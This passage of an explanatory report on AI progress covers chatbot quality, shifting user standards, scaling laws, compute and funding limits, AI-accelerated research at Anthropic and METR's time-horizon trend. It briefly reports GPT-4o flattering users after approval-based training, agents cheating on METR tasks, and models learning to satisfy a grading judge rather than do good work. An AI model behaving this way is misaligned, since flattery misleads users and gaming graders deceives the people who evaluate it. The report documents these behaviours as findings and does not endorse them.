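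### The comparison with search engines

In these cases the companies wanted to fix the product. Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) argues that a product can also decline for years because of how it earns money and what people put into it. Its example is web search, which it considers worse than ten years ago despite better servers and algorithms. Websites earn money from visitors, so marketers fill the web with pages designed to rank highly, and they find a way around each improvement to the ranking. When search engines began to favour discussions on Reddit, marketers posted their links there.

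Chatbots face similar pressures. Marketers already sell courses on getting their content into AI answers. AI companies want people to spend more time with their chatbots, and people spend more time with those that flatter them. An owner can also change the answers. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok once named misinformation as the biggest threat to western civilisation. Musk objected, and by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, which was his own view.

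The GPT-4o update supports the point about flattery, because OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and it began to flatter them. OpenAI still had the old model, so it was able to reverse the update within days. Google can't restore the web of 2010 in the same way, and a chatbot that searches online has to use the same degraded pages.

How a company makes money also matters. Subscribers can cancel if answers get worse, so subscriptions give a company a reason to keep answers good, while advertising rewards it for the time users spend. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users of ChatGPT, which brought its incentives for those users closer to a search engine's.

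The usual reply is that competition limits the damage. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and has faced little serious competition, but several companies offer strong chatbots, and users can switch between them in minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions during the Claude Code problems, and Anthropic published its explanation the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. People who distrust every company can download an open model and keep using the same version.

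Rivals and open models protect users well against one greedy or biased owner, but much less well when all the chatbots depend on the same source. If marketers spoil the web, every chatbot that searches it will draw on the spoiled pages, and an open model that doesn't search will have no information about events after its training. Competition could also encourage flattery if users choose the chatbot that agrees with them.

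Prospect also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested that AI progress might be levelling off. The models have since improved enormously on tests including the Remote Labor Index, and bad incentives would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh those gains. Bad incentives are a bigger danger for advice, news and companionship, where users often can't tell a pleasant answer from a good one.

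### When users become stricter

People complain that almost every popular AI model has become stupid, whether or not anything has changed. In 2026 the complaints were often about prose. Altman admitted in January that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5, and said OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning and programming. Later that year, in Sana's podcast interview *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick said OpenAI's models had become famous for stretched metaphors, such as comparing a conversation to a gap-toothed smile. Readers have to supply the meaning of such a phrase themselves.

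Part of that decline was therefore real. But by then readers had also seen a lot of AI prose, and a phrase that seemed clever in 2023 can become irritating with repetition.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how much people's standards had changed by using models that had stayed the same. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, get answers from two models, and vote that one answer is better, that they are equally good, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. Many of the models were fixed versions, either dated ones from the developers or models with published weights, so visitors judged the same pairs repeatedly over months.

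The study covers 1,260,967 votes on such pairs from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base of about 17%. Chen and colleagues then looked for causes other than stricter voters. If harder questions explained the rise, it should have disappeared among easy questions. If secret changes to the models explained it, it should have disappeared among models with published weights. If the arrival of harsher visitors explained it, it should have disappeared when each voter was compared with their own earlier votes.

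| Votes counted | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy questions in English | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| New voters' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

*From Chen and colleagues.*

The rise appeared in every group. Newcomers were stricter from their first vote, so people seem to have formed their standards partly elsewhere, probably while using other AI products. In 2024, voters picked the stronger model's answer about as often at the end of the year as at the start, but they rejected both answers much more often.

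Across the whole site, people's rising standards cancelled out the models' progress. An average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet people rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

The study's voters chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so ordinary users' standards may have risen faster or slower. The site identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The data do not include the text of the questions, so the questions may have become harder in ways that the checks missed. The votes also do not show whether people expected more of an answer or noticed more of its faults. The data end in August 2024.

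The size of the effect helps to separate real declines from those users only perceive. A rise of 1.71 points a month is only about 0.4 points a week, too slow to cause a sudden wave of complaints. So when complaints about one product jump within days, as they did about Claude on 29 August 2025, the product has probably changed. Discontent that grows slowly with all products at once suggests that users' judgments have shifted. For prose, the best check is to show readers old and new answers to the same request side by side, without the models' names, because the study suggests that such comparisons stay stable while absolute ratings drift.

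### What became of the early flaws

Only some of the famous flaws from 2022 and 2023 that supporters of the rule often cite as fixed have actually disappeared. Others have become rarer, and a few remain.

| Early flaw | Late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | gone from the best models | step-by-step reasoning, and programs that calculate |
| Deformed hands in images | rare | better image models |
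| Invented sources | much rarer, but still a problem | web search and better training |
| Too many words | still common | tied to good results on hard problems |
| Bad long fiction | still there | quality is hard to mark, and training favours niceness |

Early ChatGPT treated multiplication like any other text and predicted what the answer should look like. For 4,837 × 6,291 it might get the length and the first and last digits right but some of the middle ones wrong. Developers solved this by training models to work through a problem in steps before answering, and by letting products run a small program to do the calculation. Mollick says the step-by-step models also became able to solve Olympiad mathematics problems and count the letter r in "strawberry". But his interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had announced only a couple of weeks earlier that ChatGPT now counted those letters correctly.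 AI could already win Olympiad gold by then, so a fix in the best models can take a long time to reach the products everyone uses.

Image generators in 2022 often drew hands with six fingers. Hands were hard to learn because photographs show them from many angles and often partly hidden. They also take up a small part of most pictures, so a wrong finger added little to the training error. Newer generators usually get hands right, though they can still make mistakes in crowded scenes.

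Invented sources were a scandal by June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In 2026 Mollick said that the rate of invented facts had fallen but was not zero. A rarer error can be harder to catch. Suppose a brief has 40 citations. If AI invents one in five, about eight are false, and anyone who checks a few will notice. If it invents one in a hundred, the chance that the brief contains at least one false citation is

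1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

and a quick check will probably miss it. That may be how a firm as careful as Sullivan & Cromwell came to file invented citations in 2026.

Long fiction has improved least. In July 2024 Mollick suggested keeping an "impossibility list" of things AI can almost do and trying them again with each new model. His example, which Willison quotes, was writing a mystery that is satisfying for the reader to solve. In the 2026 interview he still called AI "terrible" at long fiction. It writes in clichés and in one voice, struggles with plot, and is trained to be so nice that nothing bad happens to the characters. A more capable model won't necessarily be less nice, because companies want a pleasant manner for other reasons.

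The same is true of wordiness, which ChatGPT had at its launch. Anthropic describes its Opus 4.7 model of April 2026 as quite verbose, but says the extra words make it better at hard problems. The short-answer instruction was one attempt to reduce the wordiness, and it made the model worse at programming.

So far, flaws have disappeared fastest where a computer can check the answer or do the work itself, and have lasted where the answer is a matter of taste or the flaw comes with something useful. This is a rough pattern from a few well-known cases. People remember the deformed hands in AI images partly because the improvement was so easy to see, and nobody has tracked a representative sample of early complaints. New abilities also bring new flaws. In 2022, ChatGPT could not delete a customer's files because it had no access to them, but an AI agent with access to them can.

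### What survives of the argument

This record supports only a modest version of the argument. A year from now, people who are willing to pay will very probably have access to AI at least as good as today's best, and the faults that a computer can detect will probably be smaller. It therefore makes sense to try a failed task again after a few months, but not to buy a product that doesn't work yet, since its flaw may be one that lasts.

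Mollick's rule also leaves out how fast AI will improve. He thought linear and exponential growth were the two most likely futures, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and his rule holds in both. If some measure of capability grew by 10% a year, it would be 1.6 times as high after five years. If it doubled every seven months, the middle of Mollick's range, it would be about 380 times as high. Choosing between the two requires measuring the trend.

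The argument also doesn't show that better AI will matter to the economy. If a model already fills in every form in a tax office perfectly, a better model adds nothing until it can do some of the office's other work.

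## Inputs to progress: what makes language models improve and what could slow them

Language models improve when developers use more computation or use it more efficiently. Both the amount of computation and the efficiency have grown quickly since 2020. More computation requires chips, electricity and money, which are all limited. Efficiency gains come from research, and AI now does part of that research.

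### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next word of a text. The error fell along a smooth curve as training computation (the number of arithmetic operations in training) grew. The curve was a power law, which means that multiplying the computation by ten always shrinks the error by the same proportion:

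error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation cuts the error by 11% (10^(−0.05) = 0.89). The table starts from an error of 2.0, at which a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of 13.5%.

| Training computation | Error | Typical probability of the correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 16.8% |
| 100 times | 1.59 | 20.4% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24.3% |

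Under the scaling law, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. But the law also let developers predict the result of an expensive training run from a series of cheap ones, which made the expense much easier to justify.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and found instead that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the computation should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was trained on almost five times as much text. The two runs used about the same computation, and Chinchilla did better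 on nearly every test. Hoffmann and colleagues also added a fixed term to the formula for a model's error. It represents the error that no amount of computation removes, because nobody can predict every next word.

A model's prediction error is not a simple measure of its useful skill, because the error is an average over all words, and most words are poor tests of ability. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model needs knowledge only to predict the last word. A model can therefore get much better at the few words that matter while its average error barely changes.

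Skill can also rise suddenly while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. So a developer could use a scaling law to predict the next model's error, but not whether the model could complete a task such as filing a tax return.

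### More computation and better algorithms

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. More recently, it estimated that the total computing power OpenAI uses for experiments, training and serving customers grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

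Algorithmic efficiency also improves, which means developers need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues (2026), cited by Carollo and colleagues, estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year, so the same result takes about a third of the computation a year later. Chinchilla was an early example, a better model trained with the same amount of computation. Developers find these gains mostly by trial. According to Carollo and colleagues, they often test new methods in many small training runs and use the ones that work in the large final run.

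The two growth rates multiply, because a more efficient method gets more out of each unit of computation. With computation growing fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, a developer's "effective" computation grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Since the error depends on the logarithm of computation, the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of this growth factor, which the last column of the table uses to compare speeds.

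| Yearly growth in training computation | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective computation | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 9 times | 36 times | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 36 times | 144 times | 2.0 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 0.6 |
| none | 3 times | 3 times | 0.4 |

If a company could no longer increase its training computation but efficiency kept improving as before, progress would slow to a little under half its speed. The assumption about efficiency is optimistic, because the small experimental runs need computation too. For overall progress to double in speed without faster growth in computation, algorithms would have to improve more than three times as fast (third row). This matters for the evidence on AI-assisted research below.

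### Training on checkable tasks, longer answers and tools

Scaling laws describe the stage of training in which a model learns to continue text. Much of the progress since 2024 came from later training, especially reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. Developers began to use far more computation for this, and the resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem in writing before they answer.

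Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after reasoning models arrived. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Those three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems with five attempts at each and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would have been hard to detect.

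Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may not repeat. Suppose a developer's training budget grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. Raising that share to 10% in the first year gives reinforcement learning 40 times as much computation as before. Raising it to 50% in the second year gives another 20-fold increase. After that, doubling the share again would use the whole budget, so computation for reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

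Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. A model that writes 50,000 words of working before it replies can try several methods and correct its mistakes. Epoch AI could not separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning, because both grew over the same few months. Unlike a gain from better training, this one makes each answer more expensive, which a firm will miss if it measures only how much the work has improved. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, said that its first AI features used 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task, while its latest agents might use 1 to 5 million (Kantrowitz, 2026, *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier*). At Fable 5.2's prices, 5 million tokens cost $40 if the model only reads them and $200 if it writes them.

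Tools such as a web browser or a place to run code let a model do more without new training. AI agents can also spend hours testing and correcting their work. This helps most on tasks that a computer can check, so three of the main drivers of progress since 2024 favour the same kinds of work.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in January, and collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). In August, over 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

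A researcher who writes eight times as much code with AI does not necessarily produce eight times as much research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, the formula for one worker's output gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much. METR tried several versions of this calculation, and output more than doubled in all of them. But these calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and AI can write longer code than a person would.

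METR looked for more direct evidence by reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewing around 15 members of staff over about 11 weeks. The main public measure in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to extracts published by the newsletter writer Zvi.

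METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and seldom contributes independently.

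These conclusions are hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but outsiders have to trust METR's reading of material that METR says allows several interpretations. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and news of fast progress could help with that.

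The score has weaknesses. METR warned, according to AP, that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead. Staff reported that AI made them dramatically faster, but the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all.

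### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's result would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review. The argument has three steps:

- Algorithms are only one part of progress, and training computation did not grow faster. So algorithms must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty.
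- New algorithms take both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so the work must have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the speed-up must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That brings Cotra's rough estimate for today to about 10 times.

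Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Their figure's agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra assumed that AI caused the acceleration and the staff were guessing about their own work.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano doubt that assumption. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, are also sceptical. Their employers compete with Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post whose writer also works at OpenAI, reports that such critics pointed to the missing data or to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computation.

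METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but a company also uses computation to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computation to test them. Counting this extra computation cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The model behind this result makes progress in software proportional to

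(researchers' work)^0.55 × (experimental computation)^0.45

If researchers work four times as fast and nothing else changes, software improves 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. If the company also doubles the computation it uses for experiments, researchers need to work only 2.3 times as fast for the same result. Someone who sees only the final pace can't tell which happened.

One could fairly reply to Tadepalli that if the company bought the extra computation because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still the original cause. But the distinction matters for the future, because AI could go on speeding up researchers for years, while a company that depends on doubling its experimental computation needs more chips and money each time.

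The argument also depends on how well faster researchers can make up for scarce experiments. In a formula like Tadepalli's with equal weights, ten times as much work by researchers brings 3.2 times the progress. If the elasticity between work and experiments is 0.5, as in the guidebook publisher example, it brings only 1.8 times the progress, and no amount of work can more than double progress. In that case, AI alone could not have produced the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra's first step requires. So if METR is right that AI caused most of a doubling, experiments can't be that tight a bottleneck. But if Anthropic also bought much more computation for experiments, its record is only weak evidence of how tight the bottleneck is.

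People who expect runaway progress think the loop could sustain itself, with each improvement in AI leading to a larger one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli modelled whether this could happen with a fixed number of computers and researchers. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more of each task on the same computers. Both have to improve quickly enough, because neither can replace the other. For example, an AI that can do every research task is little help if each task needs a whole data centre. The loop sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. Capability seemed to be improving quickly enough, but efficiency was right at the threshold, and uncertainty about efficiency contributed 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Naam is more doubtful, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that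 the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself.

The two estimates differ widely because they depend mainly on how much more efficient the newest models become each year, which companies keep secret. Until companies publish that figure, outsiders can say with some confidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not whether the effect will grow by itself.

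METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more details. Beyond a year, limits outside the laboratory matter more.

### Electricity and chips

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* lists several limits on growth, including delays in connecting sites to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far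 exceed what the local grids can now support, so developers will not build all of them.

A rough calculation shows what this means for AI. Suppose AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025. Three quarters of the projected increase would add 386, so they would have almost five times as much electricity in 2030. Chips also do more with each unit of power. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply a gain of about a third a year, because its computing power rose fourfold each year while its power capacity tripled. Over five years that multiplies to 4.2. Together:

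4.9 × 4.2 ≈ 20 times the computation of 2025

If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would be 243 times as large by 2030. The agency's projection implies growth of only about 37 times, even when the calculation starts from 50 terawatt-hours instead of 100. So if the projection is right, growth in computing power will have to slow well before 2030, to nearer a doubling each year.

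Electricity shortages already delay individual projects and would begin to limit the industry as a whole around 2027 or 2028. Companies can ease the shortage by generating power on site, building where grids have room, or running flexible work such as training when other customers need less electricity. Governments can approve power lines faster. A single company can also increase its computation faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI computation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025.

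Chips are a tighter limit at the moment. Memory chips have become more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues think prices may rise further while factories can't keep up with demand. A new chip factory takes several years to build, so production in 2028 depends largely on decisions manufacturers have already made. More factories, better chips and better algorithms would all help, but only the algorithms can improve within months.

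### Money

American spending on computation rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold each year, according to a summary by Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic. At that pace it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027, in line with Goldman Sachs's forecast for AI investment, and about $3.2 trillion in 2028, or roughly a tenth of the American economy. Spending cannot keep growing that fast for long, however capable the models become.

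Investors also want a return on their money. The Economist's *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026) calculates that AI needs about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a conventional return. That is almost a tenth of the roughly $35 trillion in pay and benefits that all workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, receive. Other analysts have reached similar figures.

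The largest sellers of AI models are still far from this. OpenAI's revenue runs at about $50 billion a year, and Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* reports that Anthropic expects to reach an annual rate of $100 billion in 2026. To earn the whole $3 trillion themselves, the two would have to increase their revenue 20-fold in four years, or slightly more than double it each year. They need less because other companies will earn part of it. Anthropic has grown faster than that, with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, more than eleven times its 2024 revenue. But infrastructure alone cost it $7.3 billion in 2025. It expects to pay another $518 billion for infrastructure over ten years, and it can't cancel about 80% of that.

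Those contracts make a sudden stop in spending unlikely, but they also mean that a company whose revenue falls short could be in serious trouble. Investors are already nervous. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, lost two thirds of their value between May and early November 2026 before recovering 25% in a day, according to The Economist. A shortage of money could therefore slow progress at any time, most probably in 2027 or 2028, when companies need the next large increase in funding. Strong sales would do the most to ease this limit, but cheaper chips would also help, as would governments that pay for data centres because they see AI as a matter of national security. Customers can also tighten the limit by spending less, and Big Technology reports that businesses have begun to send routine work to cheaper models that are good enough.

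### Training data

Hoffmann's rule implies that training text should grow with the square root of training computation, so if computation grows fourfold a year, the text has to double. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. Meta trained Llama 3, one of that year's leading open models, on about 15 trillion. If that amount doubled every year, a model would need the whole stock by about 2028, which is within the range of 2026 to 2032 that Villalobos and colleagues gave.

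Running out of new text would not stop progress, because developers can train a model on good text more than once, use video and sound, or buy private collections. Models can also write new text for training, which works well if a computer can filter out the mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at problems, so a few thousand good problems can provide much more training than the same number of pages of text. The scarcity is worse in subjects that have little good writing, such as the daily practice of a craft, and in which no computer can tell a good example from a bad one.

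### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which already limits its use in some fields. The real test of a lesson plan, for example, is an exam months later. By then the teacher, the pupils and luck have all affected the result, so developers can't train on that kind of outcome a million times.

Some work, such as writing a lesson plan, is hard to check automatically, but experts can write a list of criteria and a language model can mark attempts against it. This extends training to much more work, but the result is only as good as the criteria and the judge, and models learn to produce what the judge marks highly, which may not be good work. Skills learned on checkable work may also carry over to other work. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify, and it would like more benchmarks outside mathematics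 and programming to test this.

The same limit applies to AI research, where it is hard to score the choice of a question. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If that remains true, people will still choose the direction of research, and the benefit of faster experiments will depend on how well they choose.

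## Measured trends: how to extend a capability curve and how far to trust it

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon has doubled every few months. By late 2026, shortages of chips, electricity and money had delayed individual projects but had not visibly slowed its growth. Forecasters extend the trend to predict when AI will handle jobs that take people a month or a year. How reasonable this is depends on how METR measures the horizon and how well similar trends have predicted other technologies.

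### Turning test results into a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that have a clear goal and an automatic check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task's length is two hours.

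METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Most models solve nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones. To describe the decline in between, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 100% down to 0%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

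ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much its chances fall each time the task's length doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve. The 80% horizon is 3.42 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, and at 80% the left side of the formula is ln 4 = 1.386. So:

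β = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405

α = 0.405 × log₂(289) = 3.31

With these values the model has a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 20-hour task.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they solve. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

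### Turning horizons into a doubling time

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth then looks like a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates for four leading models of 2025.

| Model | Release | Months since February 2025 | Horizon in minutes | log₂ of the horizon |
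|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 9 | 320 | 8.32 |

The best-fitting straight line through the last column rises by 0.254 a month, so the horizon doubles every 1/0.254 = 3.9 months. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the other three models give 5.0 months. Adding or removing one model can change the answer by about a quarter, which is why METR uses as many models as it can and states an interval.

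METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon doubled about every seven months, based on models released since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set and estimated 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. The new tasks account for part of the change, because the old set gave 165 days for the same years. On the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. For models since 2024 the new set gave 89 days, though from even fewer models. METR updated the chart again on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached about a working week.

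The estimates seem similar but soon lead to very different forecasts. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and projects it eight months ahead under each estimate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Horizon after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 2.2 times | 88 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 times | 145 hours |
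| the same, slow end of METR's interval | 161 days | 2.9 times | 114 hours |
| the same, fast end of METR's interval | 107 days | 4.8 times | 193 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 6.6 times | 266 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 4.7 times | 187 hours |

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from there, it reaches 200 hours, or five working weeks, around the end of May 2027. At the original seven-month pace, that happens in early 2028.

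### Too few long tasks

A test can only locate a model's 50% point if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, few such tasks remained for Claude Opus 4.6. Timothy Lee reported that METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test set had only 19 tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The longer tasks in the November update are meant to fix this.

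Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In the January set, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole set, 29% of the task lengths come from experts' judgement, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with these uncertainties included. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people who were timed were all unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper.

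An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. They would finish faster than the people who did the short tasks would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this and has asked METR for it.

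### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, based on which models solved it, and compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people.

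Over most of the range, the difficulty of a task for AI rose steadily with the time it takes a person, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4-generation models whose horizon grew from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour had therefore improved less than the chart suggests. The step from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much bigger improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and stretched the scale to match, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart thus seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Extending it is risky because the tasks Nguyen and Fithian studied take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. The horizon could jump if 200-hour tasks are little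 harder for an AI than 40-hour ones, or stall if the longer tasks need something today's models lack, such as the ability to remember for weeks why they made a decision.

The link between task length and difficulty can also be weak in other fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differed widely between fields. In tests of video understanding, the time a task took humans barely predicted whether a model would succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of people and tasks. A claim such as "AI has a horizon of 40 hours" therefore applies only to the software tasks tested.

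### The Epoch Capabilities Index

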